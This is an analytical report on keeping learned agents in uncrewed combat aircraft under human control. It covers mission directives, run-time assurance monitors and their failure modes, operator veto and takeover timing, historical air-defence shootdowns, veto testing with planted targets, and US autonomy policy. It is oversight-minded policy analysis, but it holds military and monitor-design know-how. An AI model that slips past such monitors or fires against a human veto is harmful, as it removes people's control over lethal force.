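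Preparing a directive would take far longer than briefing a mission, although Devitt expects militaries to build up a library of directives and reuse earlier work. The likely danger is that commanders would then sign a familiar document without thinking it through again. Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should record why and state who is accountable. She doesn't claim that directives make every such weapon acceptable.

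### How run-time assurance enforces a limit

A directive binds the commander, but something still has to keep the aircraft within its limits. Testing a learned agent beforehand isn't enough, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). Run-time assurance instead checks what the agent does during the flight. The X-62A test described earlier blended the pilot's command with a backup, while a simpler version, the Simplex architecture, switches from one to the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them.

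Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how engineers can build the monitor. Applied to a CCA that must not cross a border, it works like this:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would go if it obeyed and then switched to a backup manoeuvre, such as turning into a loiter circle.
3. If the whole predicted path stays on the permitted side of the border and ends in the circle, the monitor lets the command through.
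4. Otherwise the monitor blocks the command and flies the backup. Depending on the design, the agent regains control as soon as the aircraft is safe or only after it meets a further condition.

The prediction matters because an aircraft can be certain to break a limit before it has done so. In a level turn, the radius is

r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load in g. At 300 metres per second and 5 g, r is about 1.9 kilometres. A CCA flying straight at the border from 1 kilometre away is still on the permitted side but can't turn in time. The monitor has to act at about 2 kilometres, allowing half a second for the aircraft to start turning. This caution has a price, because the agent can't fly directly towards the border in that last strip even when doing so would win the fight.

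The monitor doesn't depend on how the agent works, so engineers don't have to verify it again whenever they change the agent. That suits an air force that buys the aircraft and the agent separately. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used run-time checks to prevent collisions among simulated F-16s in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, even though the neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands. But as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the guarantee fails if the aircraft behaves very differently from the monitor's model of it. In the General Atomics crash, for example, a monitor that used the same faulty figures as the autopilot could have predicted the wrong path.

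Engineers have to write each limit as a quantity that must stay at or above zero. For an altitude floor, the quantity is the aircraft's height minus the floor, which instruments measure directly. No instrument measures whether an aircraft is hostile. A monitor could require at least 95 per cent confidence from the recognition software, but that checks the software's output, not the target's identity. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports a truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A decoy that copies an enemy fighter's radar signals could cause the same error.

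Errors can be common even without deception. Suppose 10 of the 100 aircraft crossing an area are enemy fighters, and the software recognises 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other aircraft as hostile. On average, it will flag 9.5 fighters and 4.5 other aircraft, so nearly a third of its "hostile" labels will be wrong. A monitor that perfectly enforces the rule "fire only at hostile tracks" could still fail to stop any of these mistakes.

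The backup also works less well for weapons. A monitor can easily and reliably block a missile launch when the CCA is outside its area, is past its time limit or has used its allotted shots. But holding fire doesn't protect the radar aircraft from an enemy that is about to shoot, whereas a loiter circle does keep an aircraft clear of a border.

### The escort order in use

In the case the commander foresaw, two enemy fighters approach the radar aircraft at 300 metres per second. Neither gives a friendly or civil transponder reply, and both use enemy-type radars. The CCAs detect them 100 kilometres from the radar aircraft, move into position and ask to attack. The pilot has 200 seconds to answer before the fighters reach the 40-kilometre line, and approves both attacks. The commander has settled in the order whether the CCAs may attack, and the agents choose which two fire and when.

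Suppose the pilot has approved only one fighter when jamming cuts the link. After 10 seconds, the CCAs may attack only that one. The 15-second rule no longer applies, because the pilot can't object to a request that never arrives. Software can handle much of this. *GURU* (2026) cites DARPA trials in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including with communications offline. But if the two fighters cross paths and their radar tracks merge, the CCAs may be unable to tell which one the pilot approved. The order doesn't cover this, so the agent has to guess or hold fire. The commander could have added that approval lapses when tracks merge, but then the enemy could escape by flying close together.

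Nobody foresaw the remaining case. The link works and both missiles have been fired. One destroys its target, and the other explodes near the second fighter, which starts losing height and turns for home 38 kilometres from the radar aircraft. If the fighter turns gently, at 2 g and 250 metres per second, it keeps getting closer to the radar aircraft for about 23 seconds, and during that time it meets every condition in the order. A third CCA notifies the pilot, receives no objection and fires after 15 seconds, when the damaged fighter has turned about 60 degrees.

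A human escort might have held fire because the fighter was no longer a threat, or fired because it could return after repairs. Retreat alone doesn't protect an enemy aircraft under the law of war, though surrender does. Either choice could fit the order because the commander never specified whether the aim was to protect the radar aircraft or to destroy enemy fighters.

One of Miller's policies might help. Suppose the commander values stopping an attack at 10 points, a missile at 2, and avoiding an unnecessary kill at 5. If p is the chance that the fighter will still attack, the agent should fire when

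10p > 2 + 5(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 0.47. The policy gives an answer in a case that nobody listed, but the agent now has to judge from a radar track whether a damaged aircraft has given up. An estimate of 0.4 spares the crew and an estimate of 0.5 doesn't. The policy systems that Miller describes were for sharing out radio capacity and helping airline dispatchers, where a misjudgement of that size would matter much less.

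### What no order foresees

The damaged fighter illustrates the main objection to control in advance: commanders cannot foresee enough when they write their orders. This is more serious because the central judgements in the law depend on context. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. *Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to take feasible steps to avoid such harm, including cancelling an attack when the facts change. Devitt herself describes proportionality as something commanders must judge for themselves, although courts can compare their decisions with those of a reasonable commander. An attack that was proportionate at 14:00 may not be at 15:00 if an airliner has come near or the target has become less important.

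Her medical comparison also supports the critics. She reports a "wealth of evidence" that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few prior conversations are thorough enough. More detail doesn't always help. She notes that a detailed phase-by-phase plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. She also summarises the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants effective supervision and the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off in time. A CCA that attacks after losing its link can't meet that standard, however good its orders are.

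Devitt replies that software, unlike a patient, can be limited to the situations its commander has planned for. This is a good reply for some air combat. Over open sea, with civil traffic kept away, few questions of proportionality arise and the main difficulty is identification. The reply is much weaker near a city or a busy air route, where the commander would have to foresee what civilians will do.

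Narrower limits reduce the number of surprises. If the escort area excluded most civil traffic, so that only 10 other aircraft crossed it instead of 90, the same recognition software would on average correctly flag 9.5 fighters and wrongly flag 0.5 other aircraft. The share of wrong labels would fall from nearly a third to 5 per cent. But the radar aircraft would have to stay inside a smaller area, and an enemy who worked out the boundary could fire from just beyond it.

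A commander can set the CCA to hold fire by default in cases the order doesn't cover. This default would have spared the damaged fighter if the order had also required the CCA to stop whenever a target's behaviour changed sharply. But an enemy could exploit this rule by pretending to retreat, or a similar rule for lost links by jamming them. The people in the radar aircraft would bear the risk, so a commander might reasonably accept the default for a distant patrol and reject it for a close escort.

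Giving a CCA authority for only a short time reduces the risk that it will act on an outdated order. If there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that events make the order wrong, the chance reaches 60 per cent over the 90-minute mission but only 5 per cent over 5 minutes. The pilot would therefore renew the order every 5 minutes. At 15 seconds per CCA, renewing it would take a fifth of the pilot's time for four aircraft and two-fifths for eight. One renewal for the whole formation would take far less time, but a pilot who has pressed the same button a dozen times may stop checking whether anything has changed. If jamming blocked renewal for more than 5 minutes, the authority of all four escorts would expire while the radar aircraft still needed them.

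## Can a human stop or take over an agent in time?

The damaged fighter in the escort example met every condition in the commander's order, so only a person who objected within 15 seconds could have spared it. Whether people can step in that fast depends on what they want the aircraft to do. An order to hold fire or break off can take effect within seconds if the person already understands the situation. Taking over the flying takes longer and can cause a crash. Even with enough time, people can make the wrong decision. In two of the best-known air defence accidents, crews had a minute or more to hold their fire but shot because they mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for an attacker.

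### Four ways to intervene

An override is any human act that stops or changes what an agent is doing. It can be a veto, a recall, a change of target or a takeover.

A *veto* stops one engagement. The person needs a good reason to doubt the target but doesn't have to know what the aircraft should do instead. In the earlier missile example, understanding the track took 15 seconds, and deciding and acting took another 7. With a human in the loop, the aircraft can't engage without approval, so a missing reply or a broken link also prevents the engagement. With a human on the loop, the veto needs a working link and normally has to arrive before launch. Some weapons allow a later veto. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that operators of the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, can abort a missile in flight.

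A *recall* orders the aircraft out of the fight. The person can give this order without identifying any target, but should know whom the aircraft was protecting. The order takes a moment to give, but a CCA flying at 300 metres per second needs about 20 seconds to turn round at 5 g, and any missile it has already fired keeps flying. The person needs a link to send the order, though a rule set before the flight can send the aircraft home if the link is lost.

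A *change of target* requires the most judgement. The person has to establish that the original target is wrong and the new one is right, which would take half a minute at 15 seconds each. The link must work in both directions because the person needs up-to-date tracks and confirmation that the agent has picked the intended aircraft.

In a *takeover*, a human takes direct control of the aircraft. The human needs to know its attitude, speed, height and surroundings, and what it was about to do. A remote takeover also needs a continuous link with very little delay. The fighter pilots in Thirtyacre's simulator began to overshoot their turns once the delay exceeded a quarter of a second. A pilot directing CCAs from an F-22 also has to keep flying the F-22.

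### Why a takeover can be the more dangerous choice

Suppose a CCA is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second when a pilot decides to take over. It loses 125 metres of height every second. If the pilot needs three seconds to make a useful input, the aircraft drops 375 metres before that input, and it still has to pull out of the dive.

The handover can also change the flight path abruptly. If the agent is pulling 7 g and the pilot's stick is centred, the turn stops, and two seconds later the aircraft is about 135 metres from where the turn would have taken it. A nearby crewed fighter may be in the way, because its pilot expected the turn to continue.

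Ordering the aircraft to break off avoids most of the problems of a takeover. The software already in control rolls the wings level and climbs away, using a manoeuvre that engineers have tested. The person sends only one short message, so link delay matters much less.

An aircraft that breaks off by suddenly flying straight is an easy target, so the escape manoeuvre has to suit the threat. An order to break off also achieves nothing if the faulty agent has to carry it out. The X-62A's disconnect switch worked independently of the agent. A CCA could have a similar safeguard if the order went straight to its run-time assurance program, which would then fly the backup manoeuvre. A human takeover makes more sense when that backup has also failed and the aircraft is high enough for the person to have time to work out what is happening.

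### How long people take to resume control

Most research on resuming control is about cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle. In a typical experiment, a person in a driving simulator reads or watches a video until an alert sounds, and researchers time the response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the alert and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent.

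An earlier analysis of 520 cases found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers of real test cars from four manufacturers were faster, at about 1.1 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed around the average will give many of the slower drivers too little time. EE World reports that Eriksson and Stanton found times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when drivers were under no pressure to hurry.

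A driver's first input doesn't show that they understand the road. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested understanding more directly. They showed 34 drivers, all aged 20 to 31, animated clips of 1 to 20 seconds of a three-lane motorway. After each clip, the drivers placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated each car's speed relative to their own. Errors in the number and position of cars stopped shrinking once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, while errors in speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds.

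That gap matters for a pilot, who needs to know both where other aircraft are and where they are going. Lu and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to match people who had been driving all along at spotting a hidden pedestrian hazard. Other studies they cite suggest that steady control may take 20 to 40 seconds to return. A person who takes the controls after two seconds may therefore start steering before knowing what to avoid.

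Designers usually give drivers a fixed amount of warning, most often 7 seconds, although the studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend anything from 5 to 15. They favour an adaptive warning instead:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over, based on traffic, the driver's posture and where the driver is looking. The warning would also include a buffer so the driver has time to complete the manoeuvre. In the studies compared, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning left a further 6 seconds. More warning isn't always better, because drivers may treat a very early alert as a false alarm.

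A cockpit could use the same method, alerting pilots earlier when they are looking elsewhere or busy on the radio. But a car often has advance information about roadworks, whereas a CCA can't give 10 seconds' warning of an enemy that it detects 5 seconds before it has to act.

### The five-second proposal

In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress guarantee people at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells would be exempt, because the projectile may arrive in less than five seconds. The group describes five seconds as a minimum and accepts that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who encourage them to question the software.

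Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the lower limit on driving, which the group calls "a close civilian analog". The group argues that people can't build even minimal awareness in under about three seconds, and that extra time helps less after about seven.

Its main source on driving is the motorway experiment by Lu and colleagues, which supports a delay longer than seven seconds at least as well. Seven seconds is the low end of the range where people stopped getting better at placing the cars, and they needed 20 seconds or more to judge speeds. Lu and colleagues had also run a small pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and three was the minimum.

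The upper limit comes from research on combat identification, in which people got worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. This doesn't show that ten seconds of thought is harmful, because a person who studies a live display for that long still sees current positions.

The group also relies on a 2003 incident in which a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. It says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact and cites Hawley, but Hawley's account contains no such figure. The British inquiry report, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide. This weakens the case for five seconds in particular, since even a minute didn't prevent the accident.

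The driving figures may also not transfer well to trained pilots. Pilots may be faster, because they practise for emergencies and would often be following a fight before any prompt from the software. The drivers in these experiments were ordinary motorists, and the experimenters deliberately distracted many of them.

Other differences suggest that a pilot could need more time than a driver. A driver can see a stalled lorry through the windscreen and knows to avoid it. A pilot may have to judge from a symbol whether an aircraft 60 kilometres away is hostile, while its crew tries to mislead him or her. Even on the road, a complex scene seems to slow people considerably. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds to young drivers' takeover times, whereas a phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.2. Driving data are therefore good evidence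 that one or two seconds is too little for someone who wasn't already following events, but they can't show that five seconds is enough to judge a target.

A law would also have to specify whether the five seconds apply to each decision and what happens if nobody answers. If four CCAs simultaneously request permission to fire and their timers run in parallel, the pilot has an average of 1.25 seconds per target. The group wants human approval to be the default, but an aircraft that waits five seconds and then fires would comply with the delay even if nobody looked at the screen. The proposal would at least rule out instant authorisation in the cases it covers. Requiring the aircraft to hold fire if nobody answers would do more to protect a busy pilot's judgement.

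### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have supervised fast, highly automated weapons for decades. The Patriot missile system, which entered service in the 1980s, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only when an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The US Army used automatic mode during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, mainly to defend against ballistic missiles.

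The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's automatic identification query got no reply. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

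The Ministry of Defence found many contributing causes. The Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They hadn't loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

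A veto would therefore have been quick and easy, and taking no action in the minute available would have been the crew's best choice. But they had no evidence that a veto was needed, because the system's label, the missing reply and the apparent course all pointed towards an attack.

Commanders responded by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at the false track, but the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

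In this failure, the safeguard depended on an officer remembering how one command would interact with an earlier setting. A safer design would have required a separate order to fire, whatever state the launchers were in. The Army's inquiry also concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight, because the crew probably didn't know they had fired at an aircraft.

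The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed the two Patriot shootdowns on unreliable identification equipment, poor sharing of information and an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks. The war involved only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. Two shootdowns in two million observations, for example, would be an error rate of one in a million. CCAs will also fly among many friendly aircraft, so even a low error rate in testing could mean several wrongful shots in a long campaign.

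The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, since people are bad at watching a reliable machine for rare failures. The Army general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement and argues that better Army culture wouldn't have fixed software whose developers had lost touch with the soldiers using it.

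### Did speed empty the operators' control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied accidents more closely. They argue more broadly that speed, complexity and the demands on operators have left people unable to deliberate over particular attacks. Armed forces reduced the human role gradually, by giving machines one task after another, rather than through a single decision. Operators now have jobs that look minor but are impossibly hard, because they must catch the errors of a system they no longer work closely with.

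Bode and Watts say that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them, and can question its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide but met none of these conditions well.

Their cases support the argument about complexity better than the one about speed. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on radar, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know this. His crew told him the airliner was descending when it was climbing, and the reused number may help explain why.

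A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data and as much time. Its captain judged that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter and held his fire. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats and the Sides wasn't. Still, the captain's decision shows that four minutes could be enough for a person to reach the right answer.

Speed was a clearer factor in January 2020, when an Iranian Tor missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. By Iran's account, the crew had about ten seconds to decide and couldn't reach its superiors for permission. The crew could still have held fire, but it had been told to expect cruise missiles.

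Bode and Watts chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Their cases show that supervision can fail in several ways, but not how often it fails, because a crew that correctly overrules its computer rarely attracts an inquiry.

The same weapons also defend people at speeds no human could match. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and found that the missiles caused no coalition deaths or damage. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine as destroyed. Official figures need some care because the Army had claimed success against 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, whereas a congressional report put the overall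 share below 9 per cent. The evidence for 2003 is stronger because other sensors observed the eight successes.

Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, because operators who tried to approve every shot would be overwhelmed. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission before firing at anything. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but Hawley thinks the requirement effectively took the units out of the fight, because a missile may arrive before permission does.

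### When the machine should overrule the pilot

Sometimes an automated system needs to take over from the human. The US Air Force began fitting the F-16 with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it pulls the aircraft up at about 5 g, at almost the last moment that would still clear the ground, and then returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

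In one case, a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up before the student could. The instructor was in a different jet, so he could not have stopped the dive or taken over himself.

Auto GCAS is well suited to preventing ground collisions because terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pilots almost never intend to fly into it. A mistaken recovery usually wastes only a few seconds of flying, and a conscious pilot can cancel it. The system also waits until the last moment to act, which keeps false alarms rare and gives pilots little reason to switch it off.

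A decision to shoot has few of these advantages. The target's identity may be uncertain, and a mistake can kill people. There is a good case for letting software block a pilot's shot at a friendly aircraft that is correctly answering identification queries, since the pilot can usually fire later if the block was wrong. Letting software fire after a pilot has said no is much harder to justify. Defence against missiles falls between these cases. Holding fire can also kill people, but the false track of 2 April shows that an apparently defensive shot can be a mistake.

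### Testing a veto with planted targets

Testers can measure how reliably operators use a veto by planting wrong targets, a method that can also expose automation bias. They would mix these targets into ordinary recommendations without telling operators which were wrong, and would simulate a realistic workload and link delay. A correct veto that arrived after launch would count as a miss. Testers would also have to count the good shots that operators stopped, because otherwise an operator could score perfectly by vetoing everything.

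Suppose operators stop 20 wrong targets out of 20. If they really miss a share p of such targets, the chance of a perfect score in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If operators stop every wrongful attack in 20 trials, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that their miss rate is below about 14 per cent. They may be excellent, or they may let through nearly one wrongful attack in seven. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299. If the operators miss one attack, showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 473 trials.

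Errors also need to be as rare in the trials as they are in real use. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, operators must review nearly 15,000 to see 299 wrong ones, which would take about 750 simulator sessions at 20 recommendations each. Planting errors more often would save time, but operators would soon learn to expect them, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten pilots who each face the same decoy 30 times provide much less information than 300 varied cases.

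Testers should also vary how much evidence of the error the operator can see. Some planted targets should have a visible clue, such as a track that follows an airline route, and others should look entirely convincing, as the Tornado did to the Patriot crew. If operators miss the obvious errors, that would suggest they lack time, attention or training. If they also miss the convincing ones, giving them longer to decide won't help unless they get new information in that time.

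## What do the rules require of the human?

Under current Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, the US Air Force could field a CCA that fires without giving anybody a chance to object, as long as senior officials had approved the design. The directive requires weapons to allow human judgement, but people can exercise that judgement in advance. A presidential order told the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September 2026, and no revised version appears to be public. The law of war sets no minimum time for a decision, and UN talks on new rules ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

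### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The central rule of the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is that their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department reissued it in January 2023.

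The rule applies to a weapon's design, which complies if it allows people to exercise judgement. The directive doesn't tie that judgement to a particular shot. When officials review a new autonomous weapon, they look for human judgement in its "planning and employment processes", so a mission commander's choices before take-off count towards the standard. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the word "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. A loose standard has some merit, since one rule has to cover everything from a homing missile to a Patriot battery, but it makes it hard to show that a particular CCA fails.

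The directive defines a class of weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and sets out how to get them approved. The phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in it, yet it is commonly believed, including by some officials, to require a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive as maintaining that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomy. This is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, where the weapon waits for a person's approval. It is true only if "in the loop" means that a person switched the weapon on and remains responsible for it.

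The directive is more concrete about testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. After the first round of operational testing, testers must check that software changes haven't degraded critical safety features. This would take a lot of work if engineers changed the software as often as they did in the X-62A trials. Developers of an autonomous weapon that needs senior review must also show, before it enters service, that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. A CCA programme would therefore have to both change its agent and recheck it quickly.

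Displays must make clear which actions the software will take and which the operator must take. Such a display might have helped the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in April 2003 without realising that they would then fire by themselves. Unlike the five-second proposal, the directive sets no minimum time for an operator's decision. It also sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks, requiring only that the risk of unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

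### Three arrangements for a CCA

How the directive treats a CCA depends on what the aircraft can do without an operator:

| Arrangement | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot approves each shot | Semi-autonomous | Not required if the CCA has no autonomous mode |
| Pilot can veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required, except for some kinds of defence |
| Agent fires within delegated limits | Autonomous | Required before development and again before fielding |

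The first exemption covers only weapons with no mode meant for autonomous operation. If a CCA also had a mode for firing autonomously in self-defence, its developers would need a review or a different exemption, even if pilots never switched that mode on.

Two exemptions could apply when the pilot has a veto. One covers local defence of crewed vehicles and staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The other covers defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations, with no mention of local defence or the type of attack. Read literally, the directive gives a supervised CCA more freedom to defend itself or another CCA than to defend a crewed radar aircraft. In the earlier escort example, a CCA could attack fighters within 40 kilometres of the radar aircraft unless the pilot objected. That arrangement would have to fit the narrower exemption, which would require a broad reading of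 "local".

Both exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, which ordinarily means equipment. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, but the directive has no separate rule for equipment with a person inside, such as a crewed fighter. If crewed aircraft count as materiel, a supervised CCA whose design never went through senior review could shoot down a fighter that threatened it. "Defending" is also a flexible term, and could cover CCAs that a commander sends ahead to draw enemy fire.

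An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's requirements on testing, displays and the law of war, and officials must document why the exemption applies. An operator-supervised weapon has to let operators end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The pilot in the escort example had 15 seconds to object and might well have been too late. If pilots usually can't object in time, they aren't really supervising the weapon, and it arguably should go through the full review. Tests with planted targets would help officials find out whether pilots can object in time, but the directive doesn't specifically require them.

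The directive permits the third arrangement, in which the agent fires within delegated limits, once the CCA has passed two reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

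A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive doesn't set a threshold for a substantial difference. For a CCA, replacing one company's agent with another's looks like a substantial change, but a monthly update might not be.

If jamming cuts the link to a CCA, commanders in the field aren't allowed to switch it to an unapproved autonomous mode. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in an "urgent military need", but the directive's other requirements still apply. For now, the Air Force's promise that CCAs won't use weapons autonomously is much stricter than the directive. The Air Force could drop that promise and still comply with the directive, provided it obtained any approvals the new arrangement required.

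### The revision ordered in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. On 5 June, the president ordered changes to the directive itself in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year thereafter. Until then, the directive had no fixed revision cycle.

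Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked whether 90 days left time to analyse the risks. He warned that a revision that shortened testing or weakened human judgement could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked for answers by 26 June, including on how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

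The Patriot shootdowns support his concern about friendly fire. But an order to update a policy isn't necessarily an order to weaken it, and the 2023 text has gaps. The CSIS paper argues for defining the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update, on the grounds that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

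The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest one available. The Pentagon may still be drafting the revision or may have finished it without announcing it, and nobody outside the government can say whether it will treat CCAs differently.

The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use such weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, although setting it up requires legislation.

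### The Senate committee's bill

Congress could put parts of the directive into law so that the Pentagon couldn't revise them by itself. On 10 June, five days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stricter than the directive, which requires only that systems be designed to allow such judgement, but the draft keeps the same undefined phrase.

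According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also requires that human operators be able to supervise these weapons and to intervene in or end an engagement. It is unclear from the reported wording whether the aircraft only needs a stop command that works while it is in contact, or whether operators must have these abilities throughout every attack. The first reading would change little, but the second would bar a CCA from beginning an attack after losing its link, even on a target the pilot had already approved.

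Weapons would also need fail-safes that allow manual control. This is a questionable priority for a CCA, because taking over by remote control can be more dangerous than ordering the aircraft to break off. Lawmakers might improve safety more by requiring a stop command that works even when the agent has failed.

Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A CCA can easily log what its sensors detected and which target it chose. Recording the logic is harder when a learned agent makes the choice, since there may be no written rule to record. Developers might therefore prefer to have scripted software choose targets, even if a learned agent flies the aircraft.

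The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could fill one of the gaps left by the X-62A trials, whose published results don't include how often the automatic protections activated. Its value would depend on what counts as a near miss. A wrong target that a pilot vetoed at the last second should count, because otherwise the repository would hold only the cases in which supervision failed.

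These provisions largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Committee approval is the latest step described in the Association's July/August 2026 report. The provisions won't bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

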